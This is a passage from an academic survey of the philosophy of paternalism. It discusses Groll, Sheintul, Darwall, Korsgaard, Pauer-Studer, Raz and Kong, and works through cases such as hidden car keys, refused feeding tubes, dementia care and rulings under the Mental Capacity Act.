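Zella's employees petition her to ban trans fats because they think a ban would be good for them. She agrees and introduces one. She treats their wishes as substantially decisive but not as structurally decisive. She assumes she has their standing permission to do what they want for their own good, but she doesn't believe she needs it. By the decisive reason criterion, Zella is as paternalistic as Eleanor, but Groll assumes that everyone will think Zella is justified. If the employees have authority over their own good, both employers fail to recognize it. If they don't, neither employer does anything wrong by ignoring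 it. So authority alone can't explain why only Eleanor is at fault.

Groll finds the explanation in what the two women believe. According to his sound judgment account, when you are trying to benefit someone whose will is intact, it is impermissible not to treat his will as structurally decisive if part of your reason is that you think he is likely to fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgment. The paternalist need only think that her own judgment is slightly better on this matter, perhaps because she has noticed something he missed. Eleanor believes this about her employees, but Zella has no reason to believe it about hers, since they agree with her.

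Groll himself mentions how an authority theorist could respond. Zella is entitled to introduce the ban, but she does so in the wrong way, as "a kind of benevolent overseer" of her employees' health. Suppose they send her a new petition a year later, asking her to lift the ban. An employer who had introduced it because the decision was the employees' to make would now be inclined to lift it. Zella would instead consider whether doughnuts were good for them, and she might conclude that they weren't. Her employees already have the same reason for complaint that they would have then, but it is much harder to notice while she agrees with them.

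Groll prefers to keep his original verdict that Zella does nothing wrong. But the reply is hard for him to resist, because it relies on his own diagnosis of Bob's case. Like Zella, Bob's second doctor did what he wanted after deciding for herself that it would be good for him. Zella's fault seems slighter because the cafeteria belongs to her company and she has many legitimate reasons to make rules about it, whereas Bob's doctor has no comparable claim over his body.

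The sound judgment account works less well for Bob's case. Groll says it explains why the second doctor acts wrongly, because she thinks Bob could have judged the risk soundly and didn't. But suppose she thinks he has judged it as sensibly as anyone could, and she still works out for herself what would be best for him, reaches the same conclusion, and announces her decision. She doesn't have a low opinion of his judgment, so on Groll's account she does nothing impermissible, yet Bob can still object that the decision wasn't hers to make. In a footnote, Groll concedes that his account is less intuitive when the other person clearly has a right to make the choice. He isn't sure whether it should replace the authority account or supplement it.

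It also implies that a doctor may take over a decision from a patient she believes incapable of sound judgment, but not from one she believes capable but mistaken. If paternalism were wrong because of the low opinion, we might expect overriding the first patient to be worse, since the doctor thinks less of his judgment. Groll explains that only a person who has a capacity can fail to exercise it. That is true, but it suggests that the wrong depends on the patient's capacity, and the standing it gives him to decide, rather than on how well the doctor thinks he is using it.

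Fox, who counts Groll among the philosophers who stress a negative judgment, argues that nobody has a moral claim to other people's good opinion. Someone who doesn't think Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but owes her no apology. If we apply this test to Bob's doctor, any apology she makes should be for treating the decision as hers. She needn't apologize for thinking that he misjudged the risk, and doing so would be insincere if she still thinks he did.

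At the end of his article, Groll notes that paternalists often have good grounds for believing that someone will choose badly, and that most of us think they still shouldn't intervene. He asks why not, if the person really will be worse off. He calls this a hard question and doesn't try to answer it, saying that an answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

The sound judgment account faces a particular difficulty when the paternalist reasonably believes that someone's judgment is poor, because it still counts her belief as part of the wrong. Darwall can at least reply that her belief may bear on what she should advise but doesn't settle whose decision it is. Someone who doubts that a person with poor judgment should have the final say will still want to know where he gets that authority, and pointing out that he has it won't satisfy them.

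### Fatima's keys

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) attributes the view that a disrespectful motive explains the wrong of paternalism to Quong, Shiffrin and his own earlier article. He says that criticisms by de Marneffe and Enoch have more or less convinced him that this view is mistaken. He argues instead that hard paternalism always violates a right, and is therefore always wrong to some extent, though it may still be justified. He places rights, along with authority and legitimate demands, among the ideas that Darwall defines in terms of one another.

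Fatima loves loud live music. Her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't start wearing earplugs, but she has ignored them. On the night of a Napalm Death concert, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't go. In this case, Rob has clearly violated one of Fatima's rights, because the keys are hers.

In another version, Fatima can get to the concert only in Rob's car, and he knows that she will take it with or without his permission, so he hides his own keys. She has no right to his car, but many people would still call this paternalistic. If hard paternalism always violates a right, Groll has to say which right Rob violates here.

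Groll proposes that a competent adult has the right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for her own good, so anyone else who does so needs her authorization. Rob may hide his keys because he needs the car, but not just to save Fatima's hearing. The right depends on why Rob acts, so Groll doesn't have to show that the matter concerns only Fatima. That would be difficult, because hardly anything a person does concerns only herself, least of all a trip in someone else's car. In 2012 he considered a very similar demand on behalf of Eleanor's employees, and thought its breadth counted against the authority account.

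An obvious objection is that such a right would forbid surprise parties, presents and gifts to charity. Groll answers that people who do these things usually assume, with reason, that the other person would welcome them, so they have implicit authorization. Couples give each other broad permission to look after one another. Students authorize a professor to run a course partly for their benefit, so she may require them to hand in drafts they would rather not write. Groll admits that this authorization may look invented to give the right answer whenever a kind act seems harmless. He replies that relationships really do differ in what people have authorized, so we have to look at the details of each one.

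People can violate this right only by being kind. That may also seem odd, but it is compatible with Fox's view that concern for someone makes paternalism less insulting, because it acknowledges that she matters, and gives the paternalist a partial excuse. If Rob takes Fatima's keys for her sake, he treats her better than a thief who takes them to steal her car. But when he hides his own keys, she has grounds for complaint only because he is doing it for her sake.

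A more practical difficulty is that Rob can easily find another reason to hide his keys. Groll notes that if Rob mainly wants to avoid having a part in Fatima's harming herself, he may not be acting paternalistically, or at least not straightforwardly so. Shiffrin makes the same point about the judge who won't help a store exploit its customer. Most friends in Rob's position could honestly say that they didn't want to help someone go deaf. The right Groll describes would then give Fatima very little protection when Rob hides his own keys, though she could still object to his hiding hers.

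### Taking over someone's decision

In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) argues that Groll has chosen the wrong right. In her example, Sam has told his co-worker Amy that he enjoys reading, and she buys him a book for his birthday purely to make him happy. If Sam has the right Groll describes, Amy seems to infringe it. Even someone who infringes a right justifiably usually owes something afterwards, such as an apology, but Amy obviously has nothing to apologize for. Sheintul doesn't think we can say Sam has waived his right, because he never told Amy so and co-workers aren't close enough for us to assume it.

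Groll has a reasonable answer. Amy's authorization could come from the custom of giving birthday presents, which doesn't require closeness. If Sam objected to presents, he would expect to have to say so. On this view Amy doesn't infringe his right, which explains why she owes him no apology.

In Sheintul's second, more revealing case, Sam tells Amy that he dislikes reading for leisure and doesn't want a book for his birthday. She gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out on a great pleasure. Groll can say that Amy has acted overridingly for Sam's good without his authorization. Sheintul thinks a better explanation of the wrong is that Amy has ignored Sam's request about something that was up to him. Sheintul proposes a right against other people taking over matters that are legitimately one's own to control, which they can do by intruding on, getting around or ignoring a person's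 decisions.

Her account, unlike Groll's, has to specify which matters those are. She suggests starting from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which would include decisions about health, education, recreation, intimate relationships, religion and property. She claims only that if hard paternalism always infringes some particular right, it is the right to decide these matters. She doesn't claim to have shown that adults have that right.

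On Sheintul's view, Rob wrongs Fatima even when he hides his own keys, because the risk to her hearing is hers to take. But suppose he hides them because he doesn't want her to use up his gas. She still misses the concert, and her hearing is still her own business, but Rob doesn't seem to have taken over any decision of hers, only made one about his car. Whether he has taken over her decision apparently depends on why he hid the keys, which is the question Groll asks. But Sheintul's account makes it clearer why the answer matters. If he hid them to protect her hearing, he was settling a question about her health that she had already settled.

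Sheintul defines paternalism as taking over someone's legitimate decisions out of concern for his good and distrust of his agency. So Amy's doubts about Sam's taste help make her gift paternalistic, but it is wrong because she disregards what he told her, not because she doubts his taste.

Groll makes a related point about the common claim that paternalists substitute their judgment for someone else's. When one hockey player substitutes for another, he simply comes onto the ice after him and needn't take anything that belongs to the other player. But when we say that Rob substitutes his judgment for Fatima's, we mean that he has put it where hers belonged. If she had gone to the concert, nobody would say that she had substituted her judgment for his. So anyone who objects to the substitution already assumes that the decision was Fatima's.

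As Groll recognizes, this argument doesn't apply to philosophers who object to a disrespectful motive in itself. They could still say that Rob wrongs Fatima by acting on a low opinion of her judgment, whoever has the right to decide. But they would have to explain why it is disrespectful to act on an opinion that is probably true. Their objection also wouldn't apply to a friend who thought her judgment excellent and hid the keys anyway.

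## Where the authority to make demands comes from

Darwall has to explain what makes the decision about Fatima's hearing hers. He can't say it is hers because deciding is good for her, since he thinks facts about a person's welfare never settle on their own what she may demand. He argues instead that people already accept one another's authority whenever they demand anything of anyone. He makes this argument briefly in his 2006 article and at full length in *The Second-Person Standpoint*. If the argument works, Rob can't consistently deny that Fatima has authority, because he makes demands on people too.

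### The argument from address

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard restates the argument in a commentary on the book. As Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, presents it, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who addresses a demand to someone, and expects him to treat it as a reason, assumes that she has the authority to make it.
2. She assumes that he can comply because he accepts the demand, and not just because he is afraid of what she will do to him.
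3. She assumes that he will be accountable, both to her and to himself, if he doesn't comply.
4. He can accept the demand and hold himself to it only if they share a point of view from which both can see that it gives someone in his place a reason to act.
5. To take up that point of view, each must regard the other as a free and rational person with the same basic authority.
6. She may therefore demand only what he can reasonably accept, consistently with his own authority.

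Darwall calls the assumptions about authority, ability and accountability the "normative felicity conditions" of a demand. A demand that doesn't meet them doesn't give anyone a reason, much as a wedding doesn't marry anyone if the officiant has no power to marry people. In Korsgaard's example of a commander giving a soldier an order, Darwall thinks the commander addresses him as a person who happens to be a soldier under her command. She assumes he can see, as anyone could, why a soldier in his position has a reason to obey.

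Most people who make demands do seem to assume these three things. The controversy is mainly about whether they also commit themselves to equality.

### Being able to answer a demand

Anyone who makes a demand assumes an ability that Darwall calls second-personal competence. A person has it if she can make demands, recognize other people's demands as reasons, and hold herself to them. Darwall thinks this is what "free" should mean when philosophers describe people as free and rational.

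Darwall draws on the philosopher Gary Watson's idea of the "constraints of moral address". It makes sense to address a demand to someone only if he can accept it and act on it. If the man standing on a woman's foot has fainted against her, she can't sensibly tell him to get off, though it would be just as good for his foot to be somewhere else. Similarly, Darwall says there might be conclusive reasons for the parents to leave their daughter's diet alone even if they could never have known those reasons. But nobody could hold the parents responsible unless they were able to work out that they should stop, and to stop for that reason.

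This competence doesn't require good judgment. The smoker who is foolish about cigarettes can still tell his friend to leave his bag alone, and understand her when she tells him not to smoke in her car. If authority depends on this competence, he doesn't lose that authority by choosing badly. That would explain why his friend's low opinion of his judgment, even if accurate, doesn't settle whose decision it is.

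Darwall also thinks that demands reveal a difference between believing and acting. Testimony depends on the speaker's reliability because beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Nobody can believe that it is raining just because someone has the right to insist on it. Darwall finds in the philosopher G. E. Moore a view of action on which deciding what to do would be much the same. A person would rank possible states of the world by their value and work out which of her actions would bring about the best one. Darwall says that if that were the whole truth, it would be psychologically impossible to decide to do anything on other grounds.

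People who make demands assume that others can comply because of the authority behind the demand. When the daughter asks her parents to stop treating her like a child, she assumes they can stop because she has the authority to ask, even if they still think she would be healthier if they kept on. Someone who accepts Moore's picture could say that the parents would stop only if they thought stopping would have good results, but complying doesn't seem that way to people who move their feet when someone tells them to.

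Darwall adds that even considering a person's claim acknowledges their authority to present claims for consideration. This authority is very limited, since the parents could listen to their daughter courteously and at length and still serve her the broccoli.

### Rank, threats and silence

Darwall holds that a demand commits the person who makes it to equality even if she outranks the person she addresses. Korsgaard doubts that he can show this, because he thinks people commit themselves to so little simply by acting for reasons. She imagines a commander and a soldier who both believe that their ranks warrant the commander's giving orders and the soldier's submitting to them. They assume that the commander has authority, that the soldier can accept orders for this reason, and that he can hold himself accountable for obeying them, but neither seems to have assumed that they are equals. Darwall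 could reply that the goodness of an action doesn't usually entitle anyone to demand it. Korsgaard answers that, in this case, the two believe that rank includes the entitlement to demand.

Families can work in the same way. Suppose the middle-aged daughter believes that children must obey their parents for as long as the parents live. She understands her parents' demands and feels guilty when she ignores them. Darwall can say that her parents are relying on her ability to see for herself why she should obey. But being able to understand the rule doesn't give her the same authority under it that her parents have.

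Threats are less of a problem for Darwall. A robber who says "your money or your life" doesn't expect his victim to think he has any right to her purse. Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, notes that Darwall distinguishes coercing someone from getting her to accept a demand as authoritative. The robber avoids committing himself to his victim's equality only because he claims no authority over her. A government that fines drivers for not wearing seat belts threatens them too, but it usually also claims authority by saying that they ought to obey, and Darwall's argument applies to that claim.

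Slavery is a harder case for Darwall, because he doesn't want to say that slaveholders contradict themselves. According to Pauer-Studer, he accepts that a slaveholder can talk abusively to his slaves, or defend slavery to other people, without committing himself to the slaves' equality. He commits himself to it only if he addresses the slaves directly and tries to justify to them his claim to own them. Pauer-Studer objects that moral reasons have weight whether or not one person addresses another. She cites Darwall's own description of Stalin, who she says was eager to justify his murders to people in general, not only to his adversaries.

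Many paternalists avoid speaking to the person they are trying to help, which makes this objection awkward for a theory of paternalism. Rob hides Fatima's keys without a word, and the mother in Cholbi's example never tells her son that she is managing his friendships. If people committed themselves to someone's equality only by addressing her, the most secretive paternalists would have the least to answer for. Darwall rejects this because he thinks we hold people responsible for violating someone's autonomy even when nobody has explicitly demanded that they refrain. He can also point out that Rob makes demands on Fatima at other times, perhaps for her share of the gas money. If Rob treats her as a free and rational person when she owes him money, he must also treat her as one on the night of the concert.

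### From assuming authority to having it

A shared assumption can be false. Two villagers arguing about which of their neighbors cast a spell both assume that there are witches. Darwall grants in a footnote that any assumption of authority might be mistaken. He says his book shows that anyone who takes up the second-person perspective commits herself to equal authority, and that second-personal reasons can have a place in a complete theory of reasons for acting. The first claim is only about what people must think if they make demands, and the second shows that such reasons are possible without proving that there are any.

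Korsgaard asks about someone who never makes demands and never resents anything. Darwall admits that such a person wouldn't be incoherent, but says that living like that is psychologically very difficult and that even Stalin felt resentment. He also thinks she would be missing reasons other people can recognize from a more comprehensive point of view. Korsgaard replies that unless this person has some reason to start making demands, she may never find out what she is missing.

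Few paternalists are like this. The parents in the broccoli case would probably be indignant if their daughter threw out their butter for the sake of their arteries. They would be relying on an authority much like the one they ignore in her, and she could tell them so. That would show that they were inconsistent, but not that anyone has the authority, because they could also become consistent by giving up their indignation.

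### The second person within

If Korsgaard's own view is right, no one can avoid this authority. In a 2007 symposium on Darwall's book in the journal *Ethics*, she argues that the first-person standpoint, from which everyone decides what to do, already contains a second person. A woman who wants another drink can ask herself whether wanting it is a good enough reason to have it. If she decides it is, she in effect makes a law for herself, and if she decides it isn't, she forbids herself the drink. Either way, she acts on her own authority and answers to herself if she disobeys. She has to make such decisions even if she never resents anyone.

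Darwall thinks people can act for reasons without committing themselves to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. His example is a "naive practical reasoner", who treats her desires as perceptions of what is valuable and tries to bring valuable things about. Korsgaard replies that this reasoner would be letting something alien govern her will. She also argues, following Kant, that anyone who accepts any unconditional requirement, even one to bring about the best results, is committed to thinking that everyone must will it as a law.

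This dispute is about the foundations of Kant's ethics, and an anti-paternalist can probably leave it unresolved. Korsgaard makes a concession that matters more. She accepts that the second person within shows only that we owe it to ourselves to treat others in certain ways, and that we need Darwall's second-personal reasons to show that we owe it to them. Suppose Rob gives back Fatima's keys because his own principles forbid him to keep them. He is then like the man who keeps a private rule against stepping on people's feet, and Korsgaard's argument alone doesn't explain why he should apologize to Fatima.

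Darwall also needs Korsgaard's idea that people can make demands of themselves, because otherwise nobody could hold himself to another person's demand. Korsgaard points out that Darwall twice quotes Kant's remark that a person can recognize an obligation to others only insofar as he puts himself under obligation at the same time. But Darwall thinks people discover that they can bind themselves when they respond to one another's demands, while Korsgaard thinks they already know it.

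Pauer-Studer wonders whether the two views really differ about moral reasoning. In one of Kant's examples, a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone honorable. Darwall says that if we blame the man for giving in, we assume he could have worked out that he should refuse. Pauer-Studer agrees, but thinks this shows only what we assume when we blame him, not that his own reasoning has to be second-personal. He already has to consider other people's claims when he applies Kant's test, because he must ask whether they could consent to the principle he is acting on. She also quotes Darwall's reply to the symposium, where he says that moral reasoning would have to take the form of a principle like the categorical imperative to lead to conclusions we can be responsible for reaching. Rob would reach the same conclusion about Fatima's keys whichever philosopher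 he followed.

### Authority as a service

Raz explains authority without starting from demands. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) sets out his "service conception", on which an authority normally has to meet two conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that the person subject to the authority is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she treats its directives as binding. The independence condition requires that it is better for her to comply with those reasons than to decide for herself in the matter at hand.

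A speed limit is a good example. Most drivers will drive more safely over the years by keeping to the limit than by working out a safe speed on every stretch of road, and hardly anyone thinks choosing their own speed is an important part of life.

If Raz is right, the parents might acquire authority over their daughter's diet by learning enough about nutrition. Only the independence condition could prevent this, and applying it requires comparing the importance of eating well with the importance of choosing for oneself. Choosing for herself would probably matter more in the daughter's case, but it might matter less for Bob, the stroke patient who refuses a feeding tube, because his life is at stake. Raz distinguishes authority from the justified use of force, so the doctor's authority wouldn't automatically permit her to operate. But Bob would have a duty to do as she told him, which is hard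 to believe.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers a man money to believe that the earth is flat, he has a reason to want to believe it, but the money isn't evidence that it is flat. In the same way, the prospect of a better meal is a reason for the home cook to obey the expert in Chinese cooking, but not the kind of reason that would make him accountable to her. Darwall agrees with Raz that an authority's directives replace some of a person's other reasons. But according to Star and Delmas, he thinks they can do so only if that person is accountable to the authority.

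Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism. Raz answered one of Darwall's counterexamples in 2010, and McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, argues that the answer seems to depend on two epistemic principles. A defender of Raz could also reply that Raz does not infer that someone has authority merely because it would be beneficial to treat her as if she had it.

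The daughter's authority over her parents tests Raz's thesis better than their supposed authority over her. Raz could say that the parents will comply better with their own reasons if they treat her refusal as final. If those reasons concern her health, this repeats Mill's practical argument, which fails when the parents judge her health better than she does. If the reasons include respect for her as the person whose dinner it is, her refusal settles the matter, but Raz has then assumed that she has a claim without explaining where it comes from. Star and Delmas attribute the general version of this point to Darwall, who says that Raz's thesis succeeds only when the reasons it starts from are already second-personal.

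### What the authority covers

Even if Darwall shows that all free and rational people have an equal authority to make demands, it doesn't follow that the daughter has authority over her own dinner. Equality means that nobody has more authority than anyone else, but it doesn't settle what each person has authority over.

A family could have a rule that any adult may throw out another's unhealthy food. The daughter may take her parents' butter, and they may insist that she eat broccoli. They all answer to one another and apologize when they slip. Recovering alcoholics sometimes agree to a similar arrangement. Nobody in the family has agreed to the rule, but it still gives everyone the same authority. The argument from address therefore doesn't exclude this rule unless there is some further reason the daughter can't reasonably accept it.

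Darwall says that people have authority over their own choices only "within certain limits", but he doesn't say what sets those limits. He also holds that a person's wishes give others reasons not to interfere, which could support both the daughter, who has her own wishes about food, and her parents. His main example is a parent's devotion to his children, which he says gives others a reason not to interfere when he acts for their sake, and the parents who serve the broccoli are acting for their daughter's sake. This leaves open whose wishes should decide what she eats.

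Pauer-Studer quotes another suggestion from Darwall's book, that free and rational people necessarily have an interest in not being subject to anyone's arbitrary will. This rules out a lot of bullying, but it less clearly rules out paternalism. Bob's doctor has good reasons for wanting to operate and can explain them to him, so her will isn't arbitrary in the usual sense. If "arbitrary" instead means any will that a person has to obey whether he likes it or not, it also includes the will of a woman who tells a man to get off her foot.

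### The charge of circularity

An anti-paternalist can't explain people's authority to demand that paternalism stop by saying that they have it wherever it would be wrong to overrule them for their own good. That explanation is circular, because the authority is supposed to explain why paternalism is wrong.

Darwall openly defines authority, demands, second-personal reasons and accountability in terms of one another, but that isn't itself a fault. Theft and ownership are similarly linked, since explaining theft requires mentioning ownership, and owning something partly means that other people may not take it. Saying that a man wronged a woman by stealing her bicycle still explains why he would have done nothing wrong if she had lent it to him, why he owes the apology to her, and why it is no defense that she never rode it. In the same way, Darwall's account explains why consent matters, why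 the person who was overruled can expect an apology, and why being right isn't a complete defense for the paternalist.

But if the man says the bicycle is his, the woman needs evidence that it is hers, such as a receipt. Repeating that theft is taking what belongs to someone else won't settle whose it is. Similarly, if a paternalist says that his friend's health is partly his own business, the four linked definitions don't show that he is mistaken.

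Darwall leaves room for an answer, because he mentions "whatever reasons stand behind or justify" the daughter's authority. These reasons can't all be facts about her health or welfare, because on his view at least one has to concern what people can claim from one another. But a premise about such claims doesn't have to mention paternalism, so the argument needn't be circular.

### An agreement among equals

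One such premise comes from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Darwall accepts a version of contractualism, but he thinks it arises from the second-person standpoint. Pauer-Studer (2014), in *Contractualism and the Second-Person Moral Standpoint*, holds the reverse, that people's authority to make demands on one another rests on agreement about principles. She asks what principles free and equal people would all have reason to accept as a basis for their relations, and she connects this with Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community of rational beings who live under common laws and treat one another as more than means.

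This approach can explain what is wrong with the family's rule about food. Nearly everything a person does affects her health, so if others could overrule her whenever her health would benefit, she would have little say over her own life. People who want that kind of supervision can arrange it by agreement, as recovering alcoholics do, so they lose little if the general rule leaves such choices to each person. The daughter can therefore reasonably reject the family's rule. A rule that lets people forcibly stop someone from crossing a bridge she doesn't know is unsafe is much harder to reasonably reject. Seat-belt laws may also be hard to reasonably reject, since wearing a seat belt is such a small burden.

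Facts about welfare bear on which rule people could reasonably accept, because how much a rule burdens people depends partly on what is good for them. But the parents don't need those facts to decide what to do about dinner. If the best rule leaves their daughter's diet to her, they can follow it without working out how much her independence is worth to her.

Pauer-Studer's contractualism starts from people who regard one another as free and equal, so it gives no argument to a commander who believes in natural rank. She would also have to explain why the daughter has a complaint that the neighbor lacks, since the parents have broken a rule that everyone, including the neighbor, has reason to accept. Perhaps the rule itself gives each person a say over her own affairs that only she can use or waive.

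Pauer-Studer also argues that Darwall's contractualism covers only what Kant called external freedom, because it concentrates on principles of right, which concern whether one person's actions leave room for everyone else's freedom to act. If she is right, Darwall's account applies more easily to a doctor who operates on Bob against his will than to parents who only nag about broccoli.

### Which objections would damage anti-paternalism

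An anti-paternalist could accept most of what Korsgaard and Pauer-Studer say. They disagree with Darwall about where people's authority comes from, but neither denies that people can make claims on one another. An anti-paternalist can therefore object to paternalism without settling that disagreement, just as the owner of a stolen bicycle can object to the theft without having the correct theory of property.

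Darwall's account would have a more serious problem if people were wrong to assume that they have the authority to make demands. But then nobody would have the authority to object to assault or slavery either, and few defenders of paternalism would want to defend it on that basis.

Wallace's objection would do limited damage to Darwall's account. As Pauer-Studer reports it, Wallace argues that agent-neutral reasons, such as the badness of someone's suffering, might outweigh the reasons that come from a person's authority. A paternalist could then sometimes be justified in overruling someone, but he would still have overruled her, and Darwall can accept this.

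The case against paternalism would be weakened more if rank could give people authority over competent adults without their agreement, though someone would still have to show that parents or doctors have such a rank. It would also be weakened considerably if meeting Raz's conditions were enough to give someone authority over another person's good. That person's right to decide would then depend on how well she chose compared with her advisers, and on how much it mattered that she choose for herself.

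The objection about scope is the most dangerous because a paternalist can make it while accepting so much of Darwall's view. He can agree that his friend is his equal, keep his promises to her and apologize when he is late. He can even let her throw out his cigarettes. He departs from Darwall only in thinking that she is answerable to him for whether she smokes.

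## People who cannot fully make or answer demands

Darwall bases the authority to make demands on second-personal competence, and some people have little or none of it. A newborn baby has none. A three-year-old makes demands but seldom sees why other people's demands should bind her. A man with advanced dementia may have had this competence for seventy years and now have it only some of the time. If paternalism is wrong because it ignores an authority that rests on this competence, it isn't clear what is wrong with making every decision for these people.

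Anyone who cares about people who cannot fully make or answer demands will still avoid cruelty and neglect. But suppose a woman with dementia is watching a quiz show, and a care worker switches to a nature film to keep her calmer, which works. Even if the film was better for her, many people would think the worker should have asked her first, or switched back when she pointed at the screen and protested.

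### Standing given in advance

Darwall says that parents may decide what a young child eats by considering only her welfare. In a footnote, he makes an exception for giving her second-personal standing "proleptically", before she really has it, because this can help her acquire it. For example, parents might ask a four-year-old whether they can borrow her crayons, and accept it if she says no. She learns what it is to have a claim, and when she takes her brother's crayons, they can remind her that he has a claim too.

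This is a sensible way to bring up a child, but it doesn't show that she has any authority yet. Her parents ask permission because asking is good for her, so they are still acting on a view about her welfare. If they learned that asking made no difference to how children develop, they would lose this reason to ask. The explanation also doesn't cover the woman watching the quiz show, who is losing her competence and won't get it back, or someone with a lifelong disability who will never acquire it.

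Darwall makes a larger concession in another footnote, where he admits that his account of why people's wishes give others reasons is "too crude as it stands", since we think we owe respect, including respect for their wishes, to children, people with mental disabilities and other animals. He refers readers to his book and to work by Christie Hartley that defends the claims of disabled people within a contractualist theory. But if the woman's wish to go on watching deserves respect although she lacks full competence, competence can't be the only basis for respecting wishes.

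Kong (2015) reports in *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care* that, according to the book, trustees can also make claims for people who can't make their own. A trustee can demand that a nursing home stop tying a resident to his chair, and can complain if the staff don't. But the demand that matters most in paternalism is that others leave a decision to the person it concerns. If the resident can't decide, his trustee has to decide for him, and she may then be as paternalistic as the staff.

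### Carl and the feeding tube

Groll contrasts Bob, who competently refuses a feeding tube, with Carl, who also refuses one. Carl is somewhat confused about where he is and why, doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and has extremely conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. But he understands that the tube means surgery, and he is adamant that he doesn't want surgery. Nobody has ever considered him competent, so he has left no earlier instructions that could settle the matter.

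At medical ethics conferences, Groll used to hear some clinicians say that an incompetent patient's wishes don't matter. Others agreed that the patient was incompetent but thought they still had to respect his autonomy. Groll thinks each side was partly right. An incompetent patient like Carl can't issue a binding order, so his surrogate, the person who decides for him, should ask only what is good for him. But what is good for him depends partly on what he wants.

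The treatment may do Carl more harm than good if he resists it, especially if it needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also suggests, more controversially, that getting his own way may be good for Carl in itself. He thinks a person can be unfit to make medical decisions and still have "enough of a picture of how one's life should go" to benefit in this way. The surrogate may therefore refuse the tube because Carl doesn't want it. His will is then substantially decisive, and she can properly tell him that she has decided, which Bob's doctor couldn't properly tell Bob.

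The sedative from Bob's case shows how limited this protection is. If the sedative prevented all of Carl's distress, his surrogate would have to reconsider. Getting his own way would still have value for him, but that might not outweigh his life. If it didn't, she could approve the operation despite his continued refusal, and on Groll's account she wouldn't be disrespecting him.

Darwall may not be able to accept this. Carl lacks an adequate grasp of the surgery, but that is different from lacking second-personal competence. He may know what it is to tell someone to stop, resent it when they don't, and apologize for knocking over another patient's tea. The smoker keeps his authority even though he judges badly about cigarettes, so it would be odd if Carl lost his just by judging badly about a tube.

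The best answer is that Carl doesn't know enough about the tube to have made a decision about it, so he hasn't judged badly. He is like the man who walks onto a bridge without knowing it is damaged. Overruling him is then soft paternalism, and it leaves his authority over other matters intact. He can still complain if his doctor lies to him or if nurses read his letters. Groll similarly notes in his footnotes that competence concerns a particular decision and that Carl keeps his rights as a patient and a person.

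People with dementia may have left instructions that conflict with what they want now, a further problem that Groll mentions but sets aside. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes her life good, take priority over her interest in pleasant experiences. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes override an advance directive if the patient now gets reasonable pleasure from life. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and so keep some authority over their well-being.

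Suppose the woman watching the quiz show wrote at sixty that nobody should give her antibiotics if she developed dementia. She is now eighty, has pneumonia and seems to enjoy her days. On a strict reading of Darwall's view, her doctors must let her die, because she had full authority when she wrote the directive, and only she could withdraw it, which she is no longer competent to do. That conclusion is hard to believe. Jaworska's view is more plausible here, because it lets the woman's present attachments count as hers, even if she can't defend them against what she once wrote.

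### The Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs these decisions in England and Wales. As Kong describes it, everyone must start by presuming that an adult has capacity. She lacks it only if a disturbance in the functioning of her brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at one time, and an unwise choice isn't enough to fail it. If she fails, others decide in her best interests, but they should consider her past and present feelings, beliefs and values, and encourage her to take part.

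The presumption of capacity fits Darwall's account well. In a 2012 case that Kong discusses, an 82-year-old woman known as KK, who had Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia, wanted to leave a care home and return to her own house. An assessment had found that she lacked capacity. Mr Justice Baker warned that professionals and judges can confuse whether someone is able to decide with what would be best for her. He held that no one had rebutted the presumption that KK had capacity, however risky it might be for her to go home.

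Kong thinks Darwall's account handles the case of E much less well. E, a woman with severe anorexia, refused force-feeding and had made two advance decisions against it. The treatment was dangerous, offered little chance of recovery and would revive the trauma of sexual abuse, and those treating her thought her refusal should be respected. A judge who had never met her found that she lacked capacity, set aside her advance decisions and ruled that she should have the treatment.

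Kong finds two views of dignity in Darwall's work. He sometimes writes as if every person has a dignity that nobody can remove, and sometimes identifies dignity with the authority of people who can hold themselves and one another to account. She thinks the second view fits the rest of his theory better and would probably support the judge's decision. On that view, if E's refusal came from a compulsion that made her unable to respond to other people's claims, it had no authority, and others could decide for her out of concern for her welfare.

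This conclusion may not follow. E might have been unable to respond when her family begged her to eat, but still able to understand what she was demanding of her doctors and to hold them to it. Kong allows that E may have been able to respond to other sorts of demands, but doubts it because the illness is so all-encompassing. The judge had reason to ask whether E could weigh the information about treatment, but an inability to do so wouldn't show that she lacked second-personal competence.

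Kong proposes asking less of the person making a demand and more of the person who hears it. She calls the skill this requires hermeneutic competence, and says it combines compassion with a readiness to learn from someone whose outlook may be very different. She takes an example from the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha is severely disabled. Sesha's carer, Peggy, was struggling to get her through some walking exercises when she noticed that Sesha kept moving her head. Peggy followed her gaze to a falling leaf, and concluded that they should do things Sesha's way, slowly.

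Peggy treats Sesha much better than the care worker with the remote control treats the woman with dementia, though Sesha hasn't made a demand in Darwall's sense. Kong is right that people can respond to someone as an individual without first finding out whether she can answer for herself. But this skill doesn't settle who should decide. E's parents knew her well and pleaded for her to have some control over the last phase of her life. Equally attentive parents might have begged the judge to save her. On Kong's account, they should keep listening to E, but her refusal wouldn't bind them.

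Considering the patient's point of view improves decisions that others have to make for him. In a 2013 case, Lady Hale said people who apply the best interests test should try to see the decision as the patient sees it, though they needn't always do what he wants. But Kong says judges have often treated the patient's participation as optional.

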